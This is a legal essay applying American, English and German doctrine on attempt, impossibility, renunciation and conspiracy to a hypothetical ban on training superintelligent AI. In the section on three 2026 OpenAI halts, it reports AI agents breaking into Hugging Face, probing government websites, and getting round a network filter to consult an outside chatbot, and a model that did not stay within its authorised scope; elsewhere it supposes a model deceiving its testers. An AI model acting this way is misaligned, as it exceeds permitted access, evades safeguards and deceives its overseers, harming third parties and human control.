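The closest cases are appeals over attempted drug manufacture, because they also concern people preparing to make something illegal. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Carlo Mazzella* (1985), the defendant ordered chemicals from a fake supply company run by the Drug Enforcement Administration. He hid the boxes under a tarpaulin by a dirt road, and agents arrested him about an hour after delivery, before he had unsealed any of the containers. The court upheld his conviction because he had every chemical needed to make methamphetamine, owned a manual called *Speed*, and had signed a statement admitting what he meant to do.

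In *United States v. Noreikis* (1973), three defendants possessed sealed chemicals for making the hallucinogen DMT and a pump with no power supply. Many of the chemicals had lawful uses, and agents found no formula. The Seventh Circuit still upheld the convictions, reasoning that the chemicals were sufficient to make the drug, the pump was useful but not necessary, and a candle would have provided enough heat.

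In *United States v. Sweesy* (2001), having three of the four ingredients for methamphetamine was enough for an attempt, together with evidence that Jeff Sweesy knew how to make the drug and had recently sold some. His neighbour had given him the chemicals as a Christmas present, and he had led the police to them. The Eighth Circuit judges conceded that the evidence was "not abundant". One of them, who disagreed only about the sentence, called the case weak and noted that an earlier jury had not convicted.

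In *United States v. Taylor* (1983), the Ninth Circuit reversed the attempt convictions because of the jury instructions, not because the defendants had too little equipment. The trial judge had told jurors that "some act" was enough, without mentioning a substantial step. Agents had found some of the necessary chemicals, handwritten formulas and assorted laboratory equipment, but no working laboratory. The court upheld the conspiracy convictions.

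So a defendant can be guilty of attempted manufacture before he starts making the drug, provided that he has most of the ingredients and there is good evidence of what he wants to make. A laboratory with chips, data and training code may likewise have most of the ingredients by the start of stage 3. Its position differs mainly because nobody has a manual for superintelligence, and lacking a method matters far more than lacking a pump. The recipes for methamphetamine and DMT are known to work, and a government chemist testified that a beginner would find Mazzella's manual difficult, but not impossible, to follow.

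The Seventh Circuit also suggested, without needing to decide the point, that manufacturing might begin as soon as someone combines two ingredients, even if there is no finished product. A prosecutor could cite this to support the wider reading of "developing" a superintelligence, which covers unfinished work.

### The example project under each test

The predictions below assume that prosecutors can prove the directors' purpose from their emails. The column on unequivocal conduct leaves the emails out, because they would not count under a strict version of that test.

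| Stage | Last act | Dangerous proximity | Unequivocal conduct | Substantial step | More than merely preparatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research on small models | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Funding and chips | No | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| 3. Precursor run | No | No | No | Possible | Unlikely |
| 4. Training to do AI research | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| 5. Model trains its successor | Yes, once people have nothing left to do | Likely, if success was probable | Possible | Very likely | Likely, once the final run starts |

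Stage 1 is too early to count as an attempt under any test. The research is useful for almost any AI product, and the drafters of the Model Penal Code meant to exclude "relatively remote preparatory acts".

For stage 2, Mandujano is the prosecution's best precedent. A laboratory that takes money specifically to build a superintelligence resembles a dealer who takes money for heroin. But Mandujano left at once to get the drug, while the laboratory still has to complete three stages of training. In England, the remark in White's case about buying poison would probably decide the question.

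By the end of stage 4 the laboratory has made the tool it intends to use for the crime. American jurors who had read the emails could easily regard that as a substantial step. Making the tool is still equivocal, because companies have many lawful reasons to want models that can do AI research. Dangerous proximity is also doubtful before the laboratory starts the final run, although a judge who gave enough weight to the danger might disagree.

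Stage 5 is the clearest case, but it may still not meet the dangerous-proximity test. The New York Court of Appeals asked whether the crime would have happened "in all reasonable probability" if nobody had interfered. If experts at trial agreed that the final run had a one-in-ten chance of producing a superintelligence, the answer would be no. The Model Penal Code doesn't require success to be probable. Someone who shoots at a distant person, hoping to kill, is guilty of attempted murder even if he will probably miss. The same reasoning should apply to directors who start the final run hoping for a superintelligence.

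### Why a precursor run is hard to classify

In stage 3 the result depends almost entirely on the substantial-step test, and on what it means for an act to corroborate a purpose. An act is good evidence of a purpose if people who have that purpose are much more likely to do it than people who don't. In terms of odds:

odds after seeing the act = odds before × (chance of the act with the purpose ÷ chance of the act without it)

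A juror might initially think there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the laboratory's aim in stage 3 is superintelligence. If every large laboratory with that aim would carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but so would nine in ten that only wanted better products, learning about the run multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.9 and raises the juror's estimate to about 22%. By contrast, if one in ten people who want to make methamphetamine would order Mazzella's combination of chemicals, but only one in a million other people would, learning about the order multiplies the odds that the buyer wants to make methamphetamine by 100,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real difference between the two cases. The precursor run is an enormous step towards the crime, but it barely corroborates the laboratory's aim.

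Prosecutors would reply that jurors may consider the run together with other evidence. The Sixth Circuit's pattern jury instructions cite *United States v. Alebbini* (2020), about a man accused of trying to join the Islamic State. He bought tickets to Turkey, collected his boarding passes at Cincinnati airport and walked towards security. Thousands of innocent travellers do the same, but the courts found that he had taken a substantial step, given the other evidence of what he was going to do. A stage 3 run could be a substantial step for the same reason if, according to the laboratory's plans, this particular model will build the superintelligence.

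American courts have not settled how innocent an act may look and still count as an attempt. In Mazzella's case, the Eighth Circuit quoted one earlier ruling that an act "need not be incompatible with innocence", and then another that refers to steps "incompatible with innocent purposes". A precursor run could satisfy the first wording but not the second. The Ninth Circuit's *Controlled Substance—Attempted Distribution or Manufacture*, a current model jury instruction, is stricter than either, requiring that the defendant's acts "unequivocally demonstrate" that the crime will take place unless independent circumstances interrupt it. Acts at stage 3 could not meet that test, because even the laboratory doesn't know then whether its plan will work. The Ninth Circuit includes California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, so this wording could matter more than the code's.

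A general ambition to build a superintelligence someday should therefore not be enough to make stage 3 an attempt. Prosecutors would have a reasonable case if documents tied the run to a definite plan for stages 4 and 5, and a stronger one if the laboratory also had no product that could use the model or had hidden the run from regulators. Without such evidence, the run is probably mere preparation, even if the director privately hopes it will lead to superintelligence.

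### Crimes that take years

Most of these defendants were minutes, hours or days from the crime. Peaslee's candle would have taken three or four hours to start a fire, and the robbery plan in Jackson's case lasted ten days. Mazzella first telephoned the fake supplier about two months before his arrest. The example project might take years, and in that time the directors could change their plans several times and half the staff could leave. These cases offer little guidance on how long a purpose formed in stage 1 stays firm enough to count, or on whose purpose matters when hundreds of people each do a small part of the work.

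These decisions are also better evidence of what an appeal court will accept than of what a jury will decide. When a defendant says the evidence was too weak, appeal judges usually ask only whether a reasonable jury could have convicted on it. The decision in Sweesy's case means that three ingredients out of four can be enough, but not that they usually are. The first jury to hear the case did not convict him.

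## Court decisions on impossible and abandoned attempts

Directors who have gone far enough to be guilty of an attempt may try two further defences. Impossibility is the argument that they could never have completed the crime, and renunciation is the argument that they voluntarily and completely abandoned their criminal purpose. The Model Penal Code and English law both reject the impossibility defence in nearly every case. The code accepts renunciation as a defence, but English law doesn't.

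### Stolen goods that were no longer stolen

Lawyers used to distinguish factual from legal impossibility. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket is the usual example of factual impossibility, because a fact he didn't know about prevents the theft. Legal impossibility means that the defendant's plan would not be a crime even if he carried out all of it. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Moran* describes a pickpocket case in which Chief Judge Ruger wrote that whether someone has attempted a crime depends "solely" on his state of mind and conduct.

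Samuel Jaffe had repeatedly bought goods that an employee stole from a New York fabric firm. In 1902 the employee took a roll of cloth for him, but the firm found out, recovered the cloth and had the employee deliver it anyway so that the police could arrest Jaffe. In *People v Jaffe* (1906), the New York Court of Appeals voted six to one to reverse his conviction for attempting to receive stolen property. The cloth was no longer stolen once its owners had recovered it, so Jaffe would not have committed that crime even by completing the purchase, whereas a pickpocket who finds a wallet and takes it commits theft. The court compared Jaffe to a man of 21 who votes believing he is 20.

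The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, followed similar reasoning in *Haughton -v- Smith* (1973). Police stopped a van of stolen corned beef, hid two officers inside and let it continue. Roger Smith met it at a motorway service area and directed it on to London. The prosecution accepted that the beef was already back in lawful custody, so the Lords held that Smith had not attempted to handle stolen goods. Lord Reid objected that convicting him would punish a guilty intention alone. He added that the law could not be so "asinine" as to convict a man of attempted murder for stabbing a corpse he thought was his sleeping enemy, which would follow from the prosecution's theory.

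In the same case, Lord Hailsham adopted a New Zealand judge's list of six ways a crime can fail. The table applies the list to a ban on superintelligence and compares Lord Hailsham's answers with the current English rule.

| How the crime fails | Example at a laboratory | Attempt in 1973? | Attempt now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person changes his mind early | The directors cancel the project in stage 2 | No | No |
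| He changes his mind too late | They stop the final run halfway | Yes | Yes |
| Someone stops him | Police cut the power during the final run | Yes, if he had gone far enough | Yes, if he had gone far enough |
| His tools or skills are inadequate | The training method is too weak | Yes, if he had gone far enough | Yes, if he had gone far enough |
| No means could achieve it | Nobody could ever build a superintelligence | No | Yes, if he had gone far enough |
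| He does all he planned, but it isn't a crime | A run turns out to be smaller than the legal limit | No | Yes, if his mistake was about the facts |

Parliament changed the last two answers in the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*. Under the Act, a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the facts make the offence impossible, and a court judges his intention by the facts as he believed them to be.

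The House of Lords nevertheless acquitted a woman who had bought a video recorder believing it was stolen. According to a summary of *Anderton v Ryan* (1985) by the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, they required proof that the goods really were stolen. They overruled that decision in *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986). Shivpuri had agreed, for £1,000, to receive a suitcase of smuggled drugs and pass on the packages inside. He believed they contained heroin or cannabis, but the powder was snuff or similar vegetable matter. The Lords upheld his convictions for attempting to deal with and harbour prohibited drugs.

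Lord Bridge had written one of the two main speeches for the majority in Mrs Ryan's case, and now said that he had been wrong. He had tried to separate "objectively innocent" acts, such as buying a recorder, from guilty ones, such as reaching into a stranger's pocket. He now thought that every failed attempt is innocent if one ignores the person's intention. Plunging a knife into a bolster is harmless, but it is attempted murder if the attacker thinks the bolster is his enemy. Lord Bridge acknowledged the help of Glanville Williams's article *The Lords and Impossible Attempts, or Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (1986), though he found its language immoderate.

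The Model Penal Code has much the same rule. New York's legislature abandoned the reasoning in Jaffe's case when it revised its criminal law in 1967, according to *People v. Ettman* (vLex). New Jersey's version, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, refers to the circumstances as "a reasonable person" would believe them to be, which may protect defendants whose mistakes were foolish.

Mistakes about the law still don't turn lawful conduct into an attempt. Suppose a ban covers training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. A laboratory that completes a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, wrongly believing the limit is 10²⁴, has attempted nothing illegal. A second laboratory knows the limit and means to break it by training a model with 300 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A faulty data file leaves it with only 5 trillion tokens, so its run also comes to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,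 but it has attempted to break the ban.

The modern rule also makes undercover operations easier. If a ban covered possession, an officer could offer to sell a laboratory the weights of a prohibited model and deliver those of a harmless one. The buyer would have had a good defence in New York in 1906 but would probably be guilty of an attempt there today.

### The developer who says it can't be done

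The example laboratory's lawyers might call experts to testify that current methods can never produce a superintelligence. That testimony could help the directors a great deal or not at all, depending on what the lawyers want to prove.

Proving that the project would have failed usually won't help a defendant. Even in 1973, Lord Reid thought that a burglar who finds the door too strong for his tools is "certainly guilty" of an attempt, and a weak training method is comparable to weak tools. The old English impossibility defence would have applied only if no method could work, and the 1981 Act abolished it. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that a neural network can become superintelligent, which nobody could prove beyond reasonable doubt in advance. The likelihood of success would still matter in a court that applied the dangerous-proximity test or the Ninth Circuit's strict jury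 instruction.

A director has a much better argument if he says he believed superintelligence was out of reach. People can try to do things they think are unlikely, but not usually things they are sure they can't do. If he expected the final run to produce only a better coding assistant, he did not intend to commit the crime, but jurors may not believe him. If he told investors that the run would produce a superintelligence, he would have to explain why he misled them and why the jury should believe him now.

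A defendant may also be unsure of the facts. Lord Reid imagined a man who marries a woman whose husband has disappeared and, unknown to everyone, has died. The man might think it highly probable or quite likely that the husband is alive, or think there is only a small chance, and Lord Reid did not know which of these beliefs would make him guilty of attempted bigamy. The 1981 Act doesn't settle this, because its phrase "the facts of the case as he believed them to be" suits someone who has made up his mind, rather than an engineer who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a run will exceed the legal limit. But a low chance of success is no defence for a director who wants a superintelligence, just as it is no defence for someone who shoots at a distant person.

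A director could be guilty under the Sanders-Casar bill's precursor clause even if he was certain his model would never lead to a superintelligence, because the clause concerns the model's traits.

Defence lawyers might also argue that the method was absurd. Under section 5.05(2) of the Model Penal Code, a judge must reduce the grade of the offence if the conduct was so "inherently unlikely" to result in a crime that neither it nor the defendant presents a public danger serious enough for the normal grade. In extreme cases, the judge may dismiss the prosecution. Arkansas has made a similar rule a complete defence, according to PocketLaw's *Mitigation*. Section 23(3) of the German Criminal Code, in the English translation published by juris, allows a court to reduce the sentence or impose none if the offender failed to realise "due to gross ignorance" that his attempt could never succeed.

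Someone who tries to create superintelligence by adding rows to a spreadsheet might qualify under either rule. The American rule is a little harder to satisfy because a judge must also consider the danger posed by the person, who might be determined enough to read a textbook and try again with better tools. Section 1 of the English Act contains no exception for absurd methods. The Law Commission, which advised Parliament on the reform, expected that nobody would prosecute extreme cases, but Lord Bridge observed that the prosecution of Mrs Ryan had proved it wrong.

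A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is not absurd in this sense, since well-informed people disagree about what current methods can achieve. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026).

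Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) were more cautious than Clark. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters with strong records. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These are not forecasts of superintelligence as a statute might define it, and someone can expect AGI in 2050 without thinking that today's methods are useless.

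A judge would not have to resolve this disagreement. It makes it hard for a laboratory to argue that its own method was absurd, but it makes it more plausible that a defendant sincerely did not believe the method would work. A director who had publicly agreed with LeCun for years would have good evidence that he was not trying to build a superintelligence.

### Whether an attempt has to be dangerous

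The judges in these cases disagreed partly because they had different theories of why attempts are crimes. On a subjective theory, a person deserves punishment because he resolved to commit a crime and acted on it, and whether he could have succeeded is a matter of luck. On an objective theory, his conduct must also have been dangerous. Lord Reid's speech in Smith's case is close to the objective theory, while Lord Bridge's speech in Shivpuri's case is subjective. Even the Model Penal Code's drafters took danger into account. vLex's *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains that they thought anyone who acts on a criminal purpose is dangerous enough for the state to intervene.

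The argument for the subjective theory is that a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket behaves the same way as one who finds a wallet, and either may try again. The only reason to acquit the first would be that he happened to choose a victim whose pocket was empty.

However, when an act is harmless, the prosecution can be left with little evidence except what the defendant seems to have been thinking. The Law Commission accepted that a man who takes his own umbrella, believing it to be someone else's, would in theory be guilty of attempted theft, even though nobody watching him would see anything wrong. An AI laboratory's records would be full of boasts, jokes and sales pitches that jurors could mistake for a settled plan. A purely subjective theory also makes a student who sincerely tries to build a superintelligence on one rented chip as guilty as the directors of the example project.

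Supporters of the objective theory have to decide whether to measure the danger when a training run starts or after it ends. In hindsight, a run that produced only a chatbot was never going to produce anything worse. But if experts would have given it a one-in-ten chance of producing a superintelligence when it started, most people would call starting it dangerous. Measuring the danger at the start makes more sense for training runs, because waiting for the result would defeat the purpose of having a crime of attempt. It would also distinguish the directors from the student, because no one would consider a run on the student's single chip dangerous.

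### Stopping after an attempt has begun

Under English law, someone who changes his mind after reaching the stage of an attempt is still guilty. Lord Hailsham took this view in Smith's case, and the 1981 Act's definition of attempt includes no defence for people who stop. Directors who started the final run and shut it down an hour later could ask only for a lighter sentence.

Section 5.01(4) of the Model Penal Code provides a defence for a defendant who abandons the effort or prevents the crime, if the circumstances show a complete and voluntary renunciation. The drafters claimed that most American authority outside assault cases already favoured such a defence. However, according to a textbook quoted in a military court opinion on Counsel Stack, most of the cases cited in support mentioned the defence only in passing, or in separate opinions by individual judges. A defendant in a state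 that hasn't adopted this part of the code therefore can't assume that the defence is available.

In Germany, section 24 of the criminal code exempts a person from punishment for an attempt if he voluntarily gives it up or prevents its completion. When several people take part, each is exempt only if he prevents the offence or, if it fails for some other reason, made "voluntary and earnest efforts" to prevent it. The law firm MTR Legal's *Legal Lexicon* describes withdrawal as a personal exemption, so an engineer who shuts down the final run would not automatically protect a director who wanted it to continue.

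A defence of abandonment is useful because it encourages people to stop. This matters especially for a ban on superintelligence, since the harm may be irreversible and the laboratory's own staff may be the only people able to prevent it in time. English directors still have a reason to stop, because they avoid liability for the completed offence, but they remain liable for the attempt. The drawback of the defence is that people could go to the brink of a crime, see whether anyone is watching and retreat without penalty if someone is.

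The code deals with this by limiting which reasons for stopping count. Renunciation is not voluntary if it is motivated, even partly, by new circumstances that make detection more likely or the crime harder to commit. It is not complete if the person has only decided to wait for a better time or pursue a similar target. But the person's motive doesn't have to be admirable. *Attempts and Renunciations* (2015) argues similarly that renunciation should be a full defence and that people can qualify without a moral reason for stopping. A laboratory that stopped only because it lost interest in superintelligence could therefore qualify.

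### What counts as voluntary and complete

In 1967, Edmund Staples, a mathematician, rented an office above a Hollywood bank vault under a false name. He brought in drills, a blowtorch and gas tanks, and one Saturday drilled partway through the floor. He came back several times, thinking he might keep drilling slowly and hide the holes under a rug, but the landlord eventually gave his equipment to the police. Staples later wrote that his life as a bank robber had come to seem "more and more absurd".

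In *People v. Staples* (1970), the California Court of Appeal upheld Staples's conviction for attempted burglary. The court accepted the trial judge's inference that Staples had stopped because he knew that the landlord had taken over the office and handed in his tools. It added that his reasons did not matter, because abandoning an attempt does not undo it. His reasons would have mattered under the Model Penal Code, but his confession would have counted against him, because he wrote that after his first doubts he "still had not given up" the plan.

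The Ninth Circuit similarly held in a 1974 appeal, *United States v. Leroy J. Bussey* (Counsel Stack), that even voluntary abandonment does not prevent a conviction once the attempt has gone "well beyond preparation". Under these two decisions, a laboratory in California that had reached stage 5 would be unlikely to succeed with a renunciation defence in either state or federal court.

Wisconsin's attempt statute looks more generous because it seems not to cover people who stop of their own accord. It refers to a crime that the defendant would have committed "except for the intervention of another person or some other extraneous factor". In *Le Barron v. State* (1966), a man attacked a woman walking home over a railway bridge and stopped when he learned she was pregnant. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his conviction for attempted rape. LexPlug's *Le Barron v. State Case Brief* explains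 that the extraneous factor could be something about the victim's condition that the attacker had not known.

Wisconsin's courts later made the statute even stricter. The notes in Justia's *2010 Wisconsin Code* (2010) record a 1979 decision that prosecutors must show the defendant was unlikely to have stopped of his own free will, but don't have to prove an extraneous factor. LexPlug's *State v. Stewart* describes two men who demanded change from a stranger in a Milwaukee bus shelter. One reached into his coat, then a third man came in and said, "Come on, let's go", and they all left. An appeal court thought the evidence too weak for attempted robbery, but the state supreme court disagreed in 1988 and refused to create an abandonment defence. It repeated that no such defence exists once the attempt is complete in a 2002 decision quoted in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *§ 939.32, Attempt*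 (2002).

Le Barron's case matters for AI because laboratories often stop when they learn something new about a model. If the directors halted stage 5 after finding that the model had been deceiving its testers, a court that followed *Le Barron* could treat the discovery as an extraneous factor, like the pregnancy, and convict. The directors would have a better argument under the Model Penal Code. Learning that a crime would be worse than expected doesn't make it harder to commit or easier to detect, so stopping for that reason can still be voluntary.

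### Three halts at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stopped or delayed work on its most capable models several times in 2026. No ban was in force and the work was lawful, so the halts serve here only as realistic examples of how a laboratory stops work.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. If a ban had covered that work, the pause would have been a postponement, since OpenAI restarted the work within weeks. The restart would also be evidence that OpenAI had never given up its purpose, even when the pause began.

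The September pause was broader. OpenAI said that it would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Under a permanent ban, a laboratory waiting for better safeguards would not have renounced the crime, even if, as a defence lawyer could argue, it might never become confident enough to resume. A burglar who will go ahead only when he finds a safer way in has not renounced burglary either. The answer would be different if the law allowed superintelligence once a regulator had approved the safeguards, because the laboratory would then be planning to obey the law.

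It is less clear whether the September pause would count as voluntary, because accounts of its cause differ. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got around a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A company that stopped only because it could not control its agents might satisfy the Model Penal Code, but one that also feared an official investigation would not, because a mixed motive defeats the defence.

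OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. If the law banned only public release, cancelling the release could be renunciation, provided that OpenAI had no plan to release the model or a similar one later. If the law banned development and the model met the legal definition, OpenAI would already have completed the offence and could not rely on renunciation, which is a defence only to an attempt.

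### What should happen to the weights

Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training so that they can restart a run after a fault. If the example laboratory stopped stage 3 when it was 90% complete, its 100,000 chips could finish the remaining 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. A laboratory that keeps the weights keeps most of the run's progress, so jurors may doubt that it has abandoned the attempt.

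The Model Penal Code does not expressly require defendants to destroy their tools to show renunciation, and there are good reasons not to insist that a laboratory delete a model's weights immediately. Investigators may need the weights to establish what the model could do, and researchers may want to find out why it misbehaved. Deleting them during an investigation could also look like destroying evidence. It would be better for a regulator to hold a sealed copy and for the laboratory to delete its own. Selling the weights to another developer would suggest that the defendant had not renounced the crime, and could make the seller an accomplice.

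In stage 5, directors would have to shut down the training run to rely on either the American or the German defence, because a model that is training its successor without human help will continue after they stop working. They would also have to deal with any copies of the model running elsewhere. If they tried and failed, and the successor turned out to be superintelligent, neither defence would protect them, because the crime would be complete. A legislature that wanted them to keep trying could promise a lower sentence for a serious effort, even an unsuccessful one.

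## Court decisions on conspiracy, applied to joint AI projects

An attempt charge depends on how far a project has progressed, and a project at stage 2 has hardly started. Prosecutors can avoid that difficulty by charging conspiracy, because the crime is the agreement itself.

### The agreement and the overt act

Reshat Shabani, accused of supplying a cocaine ring in Anchorage, Alaska, argued that punishing a bare agreement comes close to punishing thoughts. In *United States v. Shabani* (1994), the US Supreme Court answered that making a criminal agreement is an act, and quoted an English judgment of 1705 that "the very assembling together was an overt act". This is a fair answer, since telling someone "I'm in" commits a person more than a private wish does, but an agreement is still only talk, and people agree to many things they never do.

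Some American statutes therefore require an overt act as well. The general federal one is section 371 of the U.S. Code, *Conspiracy to commit offense or to defraud United States* (2022). It applies when two or more people conspire to commit a federal offence and at least one of them does "any act to effect the object of the conspiracy". The act can be lawful and much smaller than the substantial step needed for an attempt, so paying a deposit on a data centre would be enough.

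In *Whitfield v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors don't have to prove an overt act to convict someone of conspiring to launder money, because the money-laundering statute doesn't mention one. The defendants sat on the executive board of Greater Ministries International Church, which took in more than $400 million by promising to double investors' money within a year and a half. A jury convicted them although the indictment listed no overt act, and the Court upheld the convictions. Congress can require an overt act by copying the wording of section 371, as it had done in some form in at least 22 other statutes.

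The drug statute in Shabani's case covers anyone who "attempts or conspires" and sets the same penalties as for the completed crime. If a superintelligence ban used that wording, the agreement alone would be punishable, with up to 20 years in prison under the maximum in the Sanders-Casar bill. Sanders and Casar's summary mentions attempts but not conspiracy. If their bill has no conspiracy clause, prosecutors would have to use section 371, which requires proof of an overt act and has a maximum sentence of five years.

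Section 371 also covers conspiracies to defraud the United States. The Congressional Research Service explains that these don't have to involve any other federal crime. Two laboratories that agreed to mislead a federal regulator about the size of a training run could therefore be guilty even if the run was legal.

The Model Penal Code's *Criminal Conspiracy* section requires an overt act for all but the two most serious grades of crime, and an offence carrying 20 years would probably fall within those two. England's *Criminal Law Act 1977* doesn't require an overt act for any offence.

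### Why recklessness is not enough

Conspiracy liability begins earlier than attempt liability, but it is harder to prove against people who don't want the forbidden result. The Model Penal Code's drafters imagined two people who plan to blow up a building, knowing that the explosion will kill the people inside. The official commentary to the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Criminal conspiracy* (1972) quotes the drafters' conclusion that the pair have conspired to destroy the building but not to kill anyone, because the deaths are not part of their purpose. Once the pair have gone far enough for an attempt, knowing that people will die is enough to make them guilty of attempted murder too. The drafters admitted that the conspiracy rule might seem too narrow, but thought it necessary because a conspiracy can be such an early stage of preparation.

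An engineer who is certain the stage 5 run will produce a superintelligence, but doesn't care, could be guilty of an attempt under the code without being guilty of conspiracy. His colleague who puts the chance at one in ten isn't guilty of conspiracy either. In *State v. Donohue* (2003), published by FindLaw, a New Hampshire court relied on the drafters' view that nobody can conspire to cause a result recklessly. In England, calling superintelligence a circumstance instead of a result might help prosecutors prove an attempt, but it would not help them prove conspiracy, because the 1977 Act requires a conspirator and at least one other party to intend or know that the circumstance will exist.

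The drafters treated crimes that consist of risky conduct differently. A passenger who urges a driver to go faster and faster can be guilty of conspiring to speed, whether or not he wants a crash. A compute limit works like a speed limit. If the law bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, people who agree to carry out a run of 10²⁶ have agreed to commit the crime, whatever they hope the model will do.

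### A joint contract at stage 2

Suppose four parties sign a development contract. Laboratory A will contribute its unpublished training methods, laboratory B will do the training, an investor will pay $20 billion and a cloud company will provide 100,000 chips. The contract provides for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP followed by "further development". All four parties have read a prospectus that gives the project's aim as "superintelligence".

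The table shows how federal law might treat them once somebody has paid a deposit. It assumes that prosecutors can prove what each person was thinking.

| Person | What he wants or expects | If the law bans only superintelligence | If it also bans runs above 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of laboratory A | Wants a superintelligence | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| Director of laboratory B | Wants a superintelligence | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
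| Investor | Thinks the word is marketing and wants a coding assistant | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty if he knew the size of the run |
| Cloud company's manager | Believes the directors but cares only about the rent | Doubtful | Probably guilty if he knew the size of the run |

Laboratory A can be a conspirator even though it will never train the model, because the code covers agreements in which only one conspirator will commit the crime or some will merely help. The cloud company's liability is less certain because its manager knows about the plan but doesn't share its aim. This problem is common with suppliers who only sell goods or services.

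The prospectus alone is weak evidence. Companies use "superintelligence" loosely, and a sales document might apply it to a product that speeds up drug discovery but doesn't meet any legal definition. A technical annex would be much more useful to prosecutors, especially if the investor's last payment was due once the system beat human experts at most tasks on a long list. Removing "superintelligence" from every document wouldn't protect the parties, because a criminal agreement can be unwritten and even unspoken.

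English prosecutors would also have to prove that the agreed conduct would "necessarily" amount to or involve an offence if the parties carried it out as they intended, as the 1977 Act requires. A low chance of success is no defence for people who have agreed to continue until they have a superintelligence, because the court must assume that their plan works. But if they have agreed only to carry out stage 3 and then decide what to do with the model, they could do everything they agreed without committing the crime. A careful lawyer would draft the contract that way. Prosecutors would then have to prove a second, unwritten agreement about stages 4 and 5, or rely on a law that bans the stage 3 run.

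The parties can disagree about the chips, the schedule or the training method and still be conspirators, but they must share a criminal aim. The usual federal approach requires at least two people who really agree, so there would be no conspiracy if only A's director expected a superintelligence and everyone else was planning a coding assistant. Courts applying the Model Penal Code assess each defendant separately, so A's director could be guilty even if his only partner was an undercover officer pretending to agree.

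Colleagues can conspire with one another too. The defendants in Whitfield's case all belonged to one organisation, and the Congressional Research Service mentions Jeffrey Skilling, an executive convicted of conspiracy to commit fraud at the energy company Enron. In antitrust cases, American courts often treat a company and its staff as one actor, which can't conspire alone, but they have generally refused to extend that rule to ordinary crimes. The directors of the single laboratory in the example project could therefore be guilty without any outside partner, though whether the company itself is guilty is a separate question.

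### One conspiracy or many

Simon Brown, the president of a lumber company, arranged fraudulent housing loans for a 5% commission. The government charged 32 people, including Brown, with a single conspiracy, although most of his customers had no connection to one another. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court reversed the convictions of the customers who had appealed. The evidence pointed to at least eight separate conspiracies, which the Court compared to the spokes of a wheel without a rim. The jurors had heard about frauds these customers had no part in, and might have held those frauds against them.

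The spokes can form a single conspiracy if the participants depend on a shared plan. In *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947), the Court treated two agreements among people selling whisky above the legal price as steps in one overall conspiracy. Prosecutors and defence lawyers still disagree about when separate agreements should be treated this way. The New York Law Journal's *Hub, Spokes and Rim* (2019) discusses the issue in relation to the indictment of 19 parents over an alleged "nationwide college admissions scam".

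The four parties to the joint contract are plainly in one conspiracy, if they are in any, because each promise is useless without the others. An investor who secretly funds five rival laboratories looks more like Brown. Each laboratory may be conspiring with the investor, but it wants its competitors to fail. The case would be different if the investor made the laboratories pool their results, so that each depended on the others' work.

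### Liability for what the others do

In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld Daniel Pinkerton's convictions for tax crimes committed by his brother Walter, because Daniel had agreed to their scheme to evade taxes on whisky and never withdrew. There was no evidence that Daniel took part in those crimes, and he was in prison for other offences during some of them. A conspirator is liable for another's crime if it furthered the conspiracy, fell within the scope of the plan and was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the agreement.

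Everyone still in the conspiracy at stage 6 of the joint project could therefore be guilty of creating the superintelligence, including the director of laboratory A, whose contribution might have ended years before. A jury could easily find it foreseeable that B's staff would lie to a regulator to keep the project going, but would be less likely to find it foreseeable that they would break into a rival's servers without telling anyone.

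Prosecutors can usually charge both the conspiracy and the completed crime. One exception is a crime that by its nature requires two people to agree. An offence of funding a prohibited system might fall under this exception if the only agreement was between the investor and the laboratory.

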